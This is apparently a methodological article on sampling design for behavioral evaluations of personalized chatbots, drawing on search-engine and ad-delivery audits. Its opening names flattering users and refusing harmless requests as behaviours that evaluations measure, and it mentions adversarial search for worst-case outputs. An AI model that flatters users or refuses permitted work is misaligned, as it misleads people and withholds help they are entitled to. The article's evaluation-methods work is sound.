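# Sampling design for behavioral evaluations of random and personalized language model outputs

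## What does an evaluation of a random, personalized system estimate?

A behavioral evaluation measures what an AI system does rather than how capable it is. It might measure how often the system flatters the user, refuses a harmless request or favors one political party. Many such evaluations test large language models, which write text one small piece at a time, and the chat products that companies build around them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evaluator sends the system a set of prompts, scores each answer and reports a rate. Sampling design is the choice of which prompts to send, from whose account, after what earlier conversation, and how many times.

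The choice matters because a chat product can give different answers to the same question. Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same prompts into their own accounts, and also sent those prompts to the underlying models through the API, which lets software query a model directly, with no user history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers that users received. An evaluator who reported 93% would therefore have measured the model under conditions that few users encounter. The 35% describes these participants rather than all users, because they were recruited from a paid survey platform in four equal groups by race and sex.

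### One question, two answers

Suppose two people type the same request for five companies into a chat app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Jennifer Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to answer into nine layers, and the two requests can diverge at nearly all of them.

The user's account affects which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, while eligible paying users get GPT-6 Sol. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model. OpenAI may also have put two accounts in different arms of a product experiment, which an outsider cannot see. The model can also depend on the message. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT,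 described a test in which sensitive or emotional messages could go to a different model, one message at a time.

The input also includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company, not the user, places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one. For current models, Anthropic publishes a single version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, and updates to the system prompts do not apply to the API.

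The input can also include information the product holds about each person. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The software selects what seems relevant to the request, and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete, so even the account's owner cannot always reconstruct the input. Memory can also affect the wording of a web search, so two people asking for a restaurant may get answers based on different web pages.

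The last source of variation is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. Once two runs draw different tokens, their answers continue from different text. The serving system, which batches and schedules requests, can add more variation. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to isolate this variation by using fresh browser sessions and switching off memory and, where they could, tools. They ran each test question five times through the chat interfaces. Two runs on the same question gave the same scored result 94.8% of the time on average. An average like that could come from a test where nine in ten questions always give the same result and the tenth gives either result half the time. Agreement was as low as 77.5% for GPT 5.4 Thinking on one common-sense test.

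The date also belongs on the list. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three product changes that each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first neither the company's own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Decoding randomness is variation between answers to an identical input. Personalization is change caused by what the system knows or infers about the user. Subscription plans, experiments and product updates can also change answers but fit neither term well, and an evaluator has to decide whether to hold them fixed or average over them.

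### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. Let Y equal 1 when an answer shows the behavior and 0 when it does not. For a system with all these layers, the natural estimand is a nested average:

θ = E_user E_context E_prompt E_run [Y]

Each E is an average, and the innermost is taken first. E_run averages over repeated runs of one prompt in one context, which gives the probability that this input produces the behavior. E_prompt averages over the prompts a person sends in that context. E_context averages over that person's contexts, which include memory, settings and earlier messages. E_user averages over people.

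Contexts depend on the user, and prompts depend on the context. For example, someone whose recent chats concern a divorce sends a different mix of prompts from someone debugging code. An evaluator who randomly draws a profile, a chat history and a prompt separately, then combines them, averages over combinations that may rarely occur.

Each average also needs stated weights. These come from the target distribution, which is the mix of users, contexts and prompts to which the result should apply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), defines its target quantity as r_c(X), the share of responses that show misbehavior c once model X is in use. The paper starts from a distribution of conversation prefixes, where a prefix is everything in a conversation up to and including the message that awaits an answer.

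An evaluator may also want the average for only some cases. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes a model's average value across the whole target population from its average value in one given context. An evaluator who wants to know what a chatbot tells teenagers who ask about dieting needs the second, because a good overall average could hide bad responses to them. API calls with nothing in the context also hold the user fixed. They estimate E_prompt E_run [Y] for a user about whom the system knows nothing, which is well defined but can differ a great deal from θ.

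How much the weights matter depends on the claim. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored the results of 15 models on a 57-subject knowledge test under three targets: equal weight for each subject, weight in proportion to the number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' ranking stayed the same under all three, although their scores changed. One data set cannot establish a rule, but a comparison between models may still hold under poorly chosen weights that would make a claim about how often something happens wrong.

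### Averaging over turns or over users

The weights that evaluators most easily leave unstated are the ones they give to users. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and 10,000 turns in a week, where a turn is one user message and its reply. A tenth of the users account for 60% of the turns. These heavy users see a false medical claim in 2% of their turns, and everyone else sees one in 0.5%.

| | Heavy users | Other users | All |
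|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Turns in the week | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Turns with the behavior | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Rate per turn | 2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Users who meet it at least once | about 70 | about 20 | about 90 |

Averaged over turns, the rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.4%. Averaged over users, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.65%. The turn-weighted figure is the share of the product's replies that contain a false medical claim, which is useful for estimating the total number of false claims or the staff needed to review them. The user-weighted figure is the probability of finding a false claim after picking a user at random and then one of that user's turns at random. It better describes the typical person's experience, though no one in the example has a rate of 0.65%.

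The last row gives a third figure, the probability that a person meets the behavior at least once. If turns are independent, this is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a person with n turns and a rate of p per turn. It is about 70% for a heavy user with 60 turns, about 2% for the others, and 9% for the whole user base. Real occurrences probably cluster in particular people and conversations, in which case fewer people would account for the same 140 turns.

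The first two rates differ by a simple amount:

turn-weighted rate = user-weighted rate + Cov(n, p) / mean(n)

Here Cov(n, p) is the covariance, across users, between how much people use the product and the rate at which they encounter the behavior. If heavy users encountered the behavior at the same rate as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and the choice of weights would not matter.

In real data, it often matters whether each conversation or each user counts equally. The most intensive fifth of users of a health-record assistant performed 59.0% of its tasks, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). Heavy users also tend to use these systems differently. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that power users' conversations showed signs of emotional engagement more often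 than those of a control group, for some signs more than twice as often. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Requests for fiction made up 34% of conversations, but the share fell to 7.1% when they kept one conversation per user.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both per-message and per-user figures for some things that users write. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the people active in a given week. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%. The user figures are higher here, the reverse of 0.65% against 1.4%, because one such conversation in the week is enough to count the person, as in the last row of the table, so "per user" can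 mean two different things.

A sampling method can determine the weights even if nobody chose them deliberately. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly from past traffic, so their rates are turn-weighted. In the invented product, 60% of the turns drawn this way would come from 10% of the people.

### Frames, bias and variance

A sampling frame is the list or source from which an evaluator draws prompts, conversations or users. It rarely matches the target population. The OpenAI study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as most representative of this filtered subset.

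Variance is the spread of the estimates the evaluator would get by repeating the whole study with fresh draws from the same frame. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and a larger sample shrinks only the variance. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how the choice of human raters can introduce bias. A study may recruit crowdworkers, who tend to be young and educated, to stand in for the users of a healthcare chatbot, who may be older.

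If the evaluator's sampling frame for the invented product contains only heavy users, a sample of 1,000 turns gives an estimate near 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%. That interval still contains the true turn-weighted rate of 1.4%. With 100,000 turns, the interval narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%, well above the true rate, so the extra data make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

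WildChat carries this risk because it is large and its users are unusual. They came through a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat conversations from before September 2024 with random samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over the study period, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. An evaluator who measured false answers to factual questions on WildChat would give too little weight to these lookups, the most common Copilot task, however large the sample.

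Repeated runs are the narrowest remedy because they reduce only the variation from the innermost average, which is taken over outputs for the same prompt and context. A thousand runs of one prompt in an empty context precisely estimate how the model responds to that prompt in that context. Angelina Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions ten times each with no context, then again with strangers' past conversations placed before each question. On 23% of the questions, at least one answer appeared with the added conversations that had not appeared in the ten plain runs. Some of those answers might have appeared with more plain runs. Others may depend on the added context, in which case no number of plain runs would give their true frequency. Variance formulas can show how to divide a budget between users, prompts and runs, but only once the sampling frame is right.

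### Four aims that need different samples

Evaluators ask at least four different questions about behavior, and a sample that suits one can mislead on another.

Prevalence in real use is the share of turns, conversations or users for which the behavior occurs. Estimating it requires a random sample of actual traffic, or a sample with known selection probabilities that the evaluator can reweight to match that traffic.

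To estimate risk per user, an evaluator has to sample users at random and follow each one over a fixed period, because a person's chance of encountering a behavior at least once depends on how much they use the product. Even a very large random sample of unlinked turns cannot provide this estimate, since it does not show which turns belong to the same person.

The causal effect of a user attribute is the change in behavior when one fact about the user changes and nothing else does. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) defines it as a difference of two averages:

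Δ = E[Y | do(R = r₁, rest at default)] − E[Y | do(R = r₀, rest at default)]

R is the attribute, such as a stated gender, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. A random sample of real users is poorly suited to this aim. If men and women receive different answers in their own accounts, the cause may be their gender or the different things they have asked about. Pairs of invented profiles that differ in only one line remove this ambiguity, but Δ then applies to the default profile, and the effect may be larger or smaller for people with long histories. The paper also notes that changing a piece of text in the prompt is not the same as changing a trait in a human population.

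To find the worst behavior that someone can provoke, an evaluator searches rather than sampling at random, trying hostile or unusual inputs and keeping those that work. One success proves that the behavior is possible but does not show how often it occurs, and a failed search may only mean that the evaluator was not skilled enough. OpenAI scored a version of GPT-5 at 91% compliance with the company's desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It had picked the conversations for their ability to elicit bad answers, and it warns that such error rates, here 9%, do not represent average use.

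A single failure rate is also hard to interpret when a test suite mixes everyday prompts with hostile ones, because the rate depends on the mix. If the designer doubles the number of hostile prompts, the failure rate rises although the chatbot has not changed. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting grievances in online posts, describes the same problem. It divides its sentences into a uniform random draw, a group that a keyword dictionary flagged and a group that it did not, and notes that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of the last two "estimates no well-defined quantity". The paper bases its claims about the whole population on the random draw alone, or on a stratified sample reweighted to a stated target.

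## How did search-engine audits separate personalization from noise?

Search engines raised the problem of telling personalization from chance about a decade before chatbots did. Google began to personalize results for all its users in 2009, even those without an account. In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser described how some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution got news of the protests while others got travel agencies. Pariser warned of a "filter bubble", in which an algorithm hides whatever it predicts a person will not want. The anecdote does not show that personalization caused the difference, because those people may have searched from different places or at different times, or Google may have been testing a change on some of them.

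Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues developed a method for separating these explanations, described in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). They first published it in 2013 with data from Google, then extended it to Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to personalize. They collected their data in fall 2012 and spring 2013, so the percentages are old, but later auditors adopted much of the method.

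### Removing noise and measuring what remains

Hannák and colleagues listed four sources of noise that can make identical queries return different pages. A search engine constantly updates its index of the web, and its data centers may hold different versions of that index. It estimates each person's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It also runs A/B tests, in which it alters the results for some people to see whether they click more. Unlike the other three, location produces a kind of personalization, but an auditor who wants to know the effect of age still has to hold it fixed.

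Another problem is the carry-over effect, in which one query influences the results of a later one. When the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and immediately afterward for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, they got results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii, although their connection was in Boston. To measure how long the effect lasts, they opened two browsers. One searched for a term, waited, and searched for a second term, while the other searched only for the second. They repeated this 50 times with different pairs of terms. When "touring" followed "test" by less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared only seven of ten results on average, because Google added pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared.

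These findings shaped the design. Every account sent the same query at the same moment, so that updates to the index affected all of them equally. The researchers sent all queries to one fixed server address, which removed differences between data centers, and used neighboring IP addresses so that all accounts seemed to be in one place. They used the ordinary search page because earlier research had found that search APIs sometimes return different results. Each account waited 11 minutes between queries, which added up to 22 hours for the list of 120, so one pass through the list took about a day.

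An outsider cannot switch off A/B tests, or control for causes nobody has thought of. Hannák and colleagues measured this remaining noise with a twin control, a duplicate of one experimental account that they treated identically. Their test of gender, for example, used four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise. The estimate of personalization is then a subtraction:

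personalization = D(test, control) − D(control, twin)

D is how often two accounts receive different results, and the second term is the noise floor. One pair of twins gives only one estimate of it. If a search engine assigns each account to an arm of an A/B test for weeks, twins in the same arm will receive the same results throughout the study, and the auditor will underestimate the noise. Using several pairs would show how much the noise floor varies.

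### How different are two pages?

The researchers used two measures of similarity. The Jaccard index compares which results appear and ignores their order:

Jaccard = results on both pages / results on either page

Kendall's tau compares the order. It takes every pair of results and checks whether both pages rank the two the same way:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

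Suppose a control account gets results 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a test account gets 3, 1, 2, 4, 6. The two pages contain six distinct results and share four of them, so the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. The four shared results form six pairs. Two pairs switched order (1 with 3, and 2 with 3) and four did not, so tau for the shared results is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical pages score 1 on both measures.

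Each measure needs its own noise floor. In a seven-day pilot on Google, two identically treated browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 but an average tau of 0.88. They got almost the same results, often in a slightly different order. A tau of 0.88 between a test account and its control would therefore be no evidence of personalization, but a Jaccard index of 0.95 would suggest a difference beyond noise.

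Neither measure reflects the content of the results. Replacing one newspaper's report with another's near-copy lowers the Jaccard index as much as replacing it with a conspiracy site. A swap at the top of the page also changes tau as much as a swap at the bottom, though people click the top results far more often.

### What real accounts received

To measure how much personalization people encountered, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users in the United States $2 each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants routed their browsers through the researchers' server and opened a page that automatically ran 80 searches in their own accounts. For each search, the server ran the same query at the same time from two fresh accounts with almost no history. The researchers measured the noise floor by comparing the results from the two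 fresh accounts.

Participants' results differed from a control's more often than the controls' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The comparison is by position, so one new result at the top that pushes the others down changes all ten positions, even though nine of the ten results are still there. The 11.7 points therefore don't measure the share of websites that personalization hid from people.

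Encryption also confounds the Google figure. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through a proxy server, so the participants' queries traveled unencrypted while the control accounts used encryption. In the pilot, two encrypted browsers had a Jaccard index of 0.998 and a tau of 0.88, compared with 0.95 and 0.79 for an encrypted and an unencrypted browser. Hannák and colleagues concluded that noise mattered more than encryption. That is true of the order of results but not of which results appeared, since two encrypted browsers returned nearly the same ones. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore come from the connection rather than the user. The figure may also understate personalization, because Google's unencrypted pages carried a notice that some personalization was off. Both control accounts used encryption, so the noise floor measured between them could not include either effect.

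### What invented accounts received

The user study showed that results differed but not which facts about a person caused the difference. To find out, the researchers created accounts that varied in one feature at a time: browser, operating system, age, gender, location, or whether the account was logged in. They ran 120 queries from each account daily for 30 days.

Only two features had an effect beyond the noise. Logging in changed the order of Google's results, though not which results appeared. Changing the IP address to one in another state lowered the average Jaccard index to 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. Replacing one result on a page of ten gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one result on every second page would give an average of 0.91.

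Browsing and search histories had no measurable effect on search results. Some accounts ran 100 extra searches a day for websites popular with a particular age, income or ethnic group, and others also clicked the results. On Google, other accounts visited such websites directly. The simplest test used ten accounts per search engine. Each account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked its chosen outlet, such as Fox News, whenever that outlet was in the top ten results. After a month, the chosen outlets ranked about as high as they did for an account that had never clicked anything.

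Location explains part of the contrast between the real and invented accounts. Hannák and colleagues examined the most personalized Google results for the real accounts and found that most of the differences were local, such as different branches of a chain store. The participants came from 43 states, but the researchers' server gave all of them the same IP address, so Google must have learned their locations another way, perhaps from their accounts. Location also affected results for the invented accounts, but these had no history in any particular place, so only the IP address could reveal a location. The researchers gave no similar explanation for Bing, where the most personalized queries included "job creation" and "tax cuts".

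The invented histories also contained little data. Of the Google participants, 84% used Gmail and 76% used YouTube, so Google could have known far more about them than about an account with a month of scripted searches. The researchers noted that their method can detect personalization but cannot prove its absence. They also suggested that history might affect searches for only a few minutes, in which case carry-over would be the only effect to detect. The user study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a real account differs from a fresh one in many ways at once. An auditor could narrow them down by asking participants to repeat the queries with their account history switched off. The same step would help in audits of chatbot memory, because an invented profile contains only what its designer thought to include.

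### Averages that depend on the query list

The 120 queries came mostly from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2011, with ten health topics from the medical site WebMD. For the user study, the researchers drew 50 queries from the same categories and chose another 30 themselves. They left out searches meant to reach a particular website, since these have a single right answer and little room for personalization. The list is sensible for finding personalization, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all searches that Google personalizes.

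The mix of queries affects the overall share of identical results because that share varies by topic. Across the experiments with invented accounts, 88% of Google results were identical for "what is" questions, compared with 66% for gadget queries. A list with equal numbers of both would average 77%, and a list with nine "what is" questions for every gadget query would average about 86%.

In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) chose queries more systematically for an audit of Amazon. They started from the topics "vaccine" and "vaccine controversies" in Google Trends, followed its lists of related topics, and collected popular queries from Google Trends and Amazon's search suggestions. Removing duplicates, queries about animals and very specific queries left 48. They found that 10.47% of search results promoted health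 misinformation.

That percentage is an equally weighted average over 15 days, 48 queries and five ways of sorting the results. Results sorted from highest to lowest price therefore count as much as Amazon's default order, although Juneja and Mitra thought shoppers were less likely to sort that way. Google Trends also reflects what people search for on the web, which may differ from what they look for in a shop. These queries did turn up misinformation, but a different weighting could raise or lower the rate.

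### Differences without a noise floor

In 2018 DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google, published *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, which concluded that Google put its users in a filter bubble. At 9 p.m. Eastern time one evening, 87 volunteers across the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first in a private window while logged out, then in a normal one. In the private window, 52 of the 76 people on desktop computers saw a results page for "gun control" that nobody else saw, and 70 saw a unique page for "vaccinations".

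DuckDuckGo tried to rule out other causes by having everyone search at the same time and replacing links to local websites with a placeholder. But the study had no twin control, in which two identical browsers search from the same place at the same moment. Without one, it could not show how many different pages Google would have produced for identical users.

Counting unique pages makes this gap worse, because a little randomness in each part of a page produces many combinations. Suppose a search engine used no information about its users but made ten independent coin flips for each page, each deciding one small detail. It could produce 1,024 different pages, and about 93% of 76 people would see a page that no one else saw. The observed share for "vaccinations" was 92%. Google may not work this way, but the example shows that a high share of unique pages is weak evidence of personalization.

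DuckDuckGo argued that an A/B test would show most people the same page and give a few slight differences. That would be true of a single small test, but a company may run many at once. DuckDuckGo also compared pages by counting the changes needed to turn one list of websites into the other. For "gun control", a person's private and normal pages differed by 1.03 changes on average, while the private pages of two random people differed by 2.89. DuckDuckGo took this as a sign that Google recognized people even in private windows. But two windows on one computer also share a location and a connection, and replacing local links does not remove the effect of location on how Google ranks national websites.

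Google's reply raised the main methodological objection to DuckDuckGo's study. A spokesperson said the study treated every difference as personalization and had not controlled well for time and location, as Southern reported in *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*. In a thread that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Google also listed language settings, devices and data centers as causes, and invited people to compare a normal window with a private one. That test also needs a noise floor, which a second private window opened at the same moment would provide. Google had an interest in the answer, and its reply included no measurements. Neither the study nor the reply established how much Google personalized results.

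A control can also differ from the treatment in too many ways. *You can't see what you can't see*, a 2019 study of searching at work, compared results on participants' office computers with results from a virtual machine and from the search engine Startpage over Tor, which hides the user's location. The Startpage comparison changes the search service and apparent location along with the personal history, so it cannot isolate the effect of the history.

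### A waiting time from another product

The 11-minute wait came from a 2012 experiment on Google. Hannák and colleagues ran the same test on Bing and DuckDuckGo and found no carry-over. The right wait therefore depends on the product and when it is tested.

In *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, Hussein and Eldardiry (2020) nevertheless applied Google's figure to Amazon. They waited 20 minutes between searches to be safe, but did not test for carry-over on Amazon. The waits between their 29 queries added up to more than nine hours a day. If Amazon had no carry-over, a shorter wait would have left time for more queries or accounts, but 20 minutes was too short if a search there influenced results for an hour. Running the two-browser test on Amazon first would have shown how long they needed to wait.

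Juneja and Mitra handled carry-over in two other ways. For searches without an account, they closed the browser and deleted its cookies after every query. This removes stored history along with carry-over, so it suits a study of users the site knows nothing about. For accounts with a history, they left carry-over in place because it affected all accounts equally. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, a 2023 audit of YouTube, similarly gave every participant the same queries in the same order.

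Running searches in the same order in every account makes comparisons between accounts fairer, because an order effect that adds the same amount to every account cancels when one account's results are subtracted from another's. The effect remains in any rate the auditor reports, such as the share of results with misinformation. It also fails to cancel if an account's history changes the effect, for example if a search for "vaccine" influences the next search more strongly in an account that has viewed anti-vaccine books.

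The two Amazon audits also show why duplicates matter. Hussein and Eldardiry used 12 accounts, one for each combination of action (browsing products, adding them to a wish list or adding them to a cart) and product type (promoting vaccine misinformation, opposing it, neutral or a mix). With only one account per combination, a difference between combinations could have come from the accounts themselves. They found no effect on search results but a clear one on homepages, which recommended more misinformation to accounts that had handled such products. Juneja and Mitra used 40 accounts, including two controls and a twin for each. They also found that homepages followed an account's history, while results sorted by customer reviews, lowest price or newest arrival did not. This agreement makes the homepage finding more credible than one account per combination could. The audits also show that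 findings about one part of a website may not apply to another.

### What people see and what they click

In most of these audits, the researchers chose the queries. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) recorded what people saw during their own searches. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each Google results page they opened, except in private windows. The published analysis covers 275 people during the US election season in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023).

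Robertson and colleagues distinguished exposure (the links that appeared on a person's results pages), follows (the links the person then visited from those pages) and engagement (everything the person visited on the web, whether or not it came from a search). They scored each news site from −1, if only registered Democrats in a large panel shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only registered Republicans did. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. These figures come from the 2022 preprint, whose samples differ slightly from those in the published version.

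| Partisan gap in news | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement across the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, the scores of Fox News and Breitbart differ by 0.134. Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but the news they chose from it differed more. An auditor who used clicks as a stand-in for what Google showed would have overestimated the gap in displayed news by a factor of 1.7 in 2018 and 2.6 in 2020.

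Exposure also depends on the queries users write. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news than independents did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for query wording. No control account sent the same queries at the same moment, so the study cannot isolate the effect of an account's history, which Hannák and colleagues tried to do. But it does measure what these people received from the queries they actually typed, which a study with a fixed list of queries cannot do.

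The small partisan gap is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which politics was the most personalized topic, because the two studies measured different things. The Jaccard index falls whenever one result replaces another, while the partisan score changes only if the new result has a different audience. A search engine can vary its political results a great deal from place to place without giving Republicans more conservative news.

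The sample also has limits. In 2018 the researchers deliberately recruited many strong partisans, who made up about 63% of participants, and in both years people chose whether to install the extension. Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* reports 1,021 volunteers, about two-thirds of whom appear in the published exposure data. The extension ran only on desktop computers. In the 2020 preprint data, 7.2% of participants, or about 33 people, made 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites that came from Google results. The average could have changed noticeably if a few of them had declined to take part.

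## What did ad-delivery audits reveal about who receives which output?

Search-engine auditors chose a user and a query, then recorded the page that came back. Advertisers start with a known output, their own ad, and find out afterward what kinds of people received it. Audits of advertising have therefore examined how a platform selects the people who see each output, which a fixed list of queries cannot show.

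### From advertiser to viewer

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the path of a Facebook ad into two stages. In the first, the advertiser writes the ad, defines an audience (for example, all adults in the United States), and sets a budget and an objective, such as views or clicks. In the second, Facebook delivers the ad. Each time someone in that audience has a free ad slot on the screen, Facebook runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person.

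Facebook's documentation from that time describes ranking ads by a "total value" that combines the bid, an estimate of how well the ad performs with users in general, and a prediction of how interesting the particular user will find it. An ad with a lower bid can therefore win if Facebook predicts that the user will find it more interesting.

An ad can reach mostly men because the advertiser aimed it at men, competitors outbid the advertiser for women, Facebook predicted that men would respond, or more men were online that day. The advertiser receives only totals by age, gender and region, which do not distinguish between these causes.

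### Randomly assigned browsers

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested whether a user's stated gender changes the ads that Google shows. Their tool, AdFisher, opened browsers with no history and set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for a random half and male for the other half. All the browsers then visited 100 popular job websites and collected the Google ads on the *Times of India* news site.

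The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, so they ran 100 batches of ten. They compared browsers only within a batch because ads change over time. They used 90 batches to train a classifier to predict a browser's gender setting from the ads it received. On the remaining ten batches, its predictions were correct 93% of the time. The most predictive ads were for a career coaching service that advertised executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

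To check whether chance could explain such a result, the researchers used a permutation test. If the gender setting has no effect, "male" and "female" are arbitrary labels, and any other random assignment of the labels was as likely as the real one. Suppose six browsers receive the following numbers of executive job ads:

| Setting | Ads received by each browser | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 6, 5, 2 | 13 |
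| Female | 3, 1, 0 | 4 |

There are 20 ways to choose three of the six browsers to label male. Only two give a male total of 13 or more, the real assignment (6 + 5 + 2) and one other (6 + 5 + 3). The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so a setting with no effect would produce a male total this high one time in ten. Even if the male browsers had received the three highest counts, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, so six browsers cannot give a result below the usual 5% threshold. A second batch of six would raise the number of possible assignments to 20 × 20 = 400, because the test shuffles labels only within each batch.

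AdFisher applied the same logic to the classifier's accuracy. Ten batches of ten allow too many assignments to list, so it sampled a million of them at random. The p-value, corrected for the number of experiments, was below 0.00005.

The test treats each browser, not each ad, as one observation. Ads are not independent, because a browser often receives the same ad several times and the ads shown to all the browsers draw on the same advertisers' budgets. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) compared groups of browsers that had received identical treatment, so any significant difference was a false positive. Across the repeated runs, a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, found a significant difference 12 times, while each permutation test did so once. An evaluator who collects ten answers from each of 100 chatbot accounts and counts them as 1,000 independent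 observations risks the same false positives.

The gender result came from May 2014, and three repeats or variations in July found no significant difference. By then the coaching service's ads had fallen from 2,170 appearances to 48, and all 48 were shown to male browsers. But browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received ads for one rehabilitation center 3,309 times in May, while the control group received none, and all three July versions of that experiment also found a significant effect. Google's settings page, which is supposed to show users what Google has inferred about them, listed no interests for the browsers in the May experiment.

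Random assignment shows that the setting caused the difference in May, but it does not show how many real women were affected. Datta and colleagues note that a claim about all users would require a random sample of people, connections, browsers and behavior. They also could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible for the difference.

### One audience, different viewers

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on their own Facebook ads, which let them hold the advertiser's choices fixed. In a typical experiment, they ran several ads at the same time, targeted at the same audience and with the same budget, and changed only the content. They counted only differences between the audiences of these ads as evidence of skew, since a single ad's audience might be uneven because more women than men were online.

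One experiment kept an ad's content fixed and varied its budget from $1 to $50 a day. Men made up more than 55% of viewers at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is likely because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of those auctions.

The ad's content had a larger effect on who saw it. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. Most of this difference came from the image. With a blank image and no text, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively, and adding the text changed little.

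The researchers then made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. They aimed these ads at all US adults, and the audience was still 58% male when the hidden pictures were chosen to appeal to men, compared with 44% when they were chosen to appeal to women. Viewers could not have been reacting to the hidden pictures, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the images and used the result to choose the audience.

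Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers estimated it using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and address. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of regions and a similar number of Black voters from another, then inferred race from the region in which Facebook reported each view. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these regions.

They used this method on ads for 11 kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads also differed. An estimated 27% of the audience was white for luxury rentals, compared with 49% for cheap houses for sale.

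The housing estimates are better controlled than the racial estimates for job ads. The researchers ran each housing ad twice and swapped the regions for Black and white voters the second time, so that local tastes would not be mistaken for racial differences. They did not do this for the job ads, so local interest in lumber work, for example, could explain part of the racial skew in their delivery. Local interest would not explain the gender skew, because Facebook reports gender directly.

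### Skew or qualifications?

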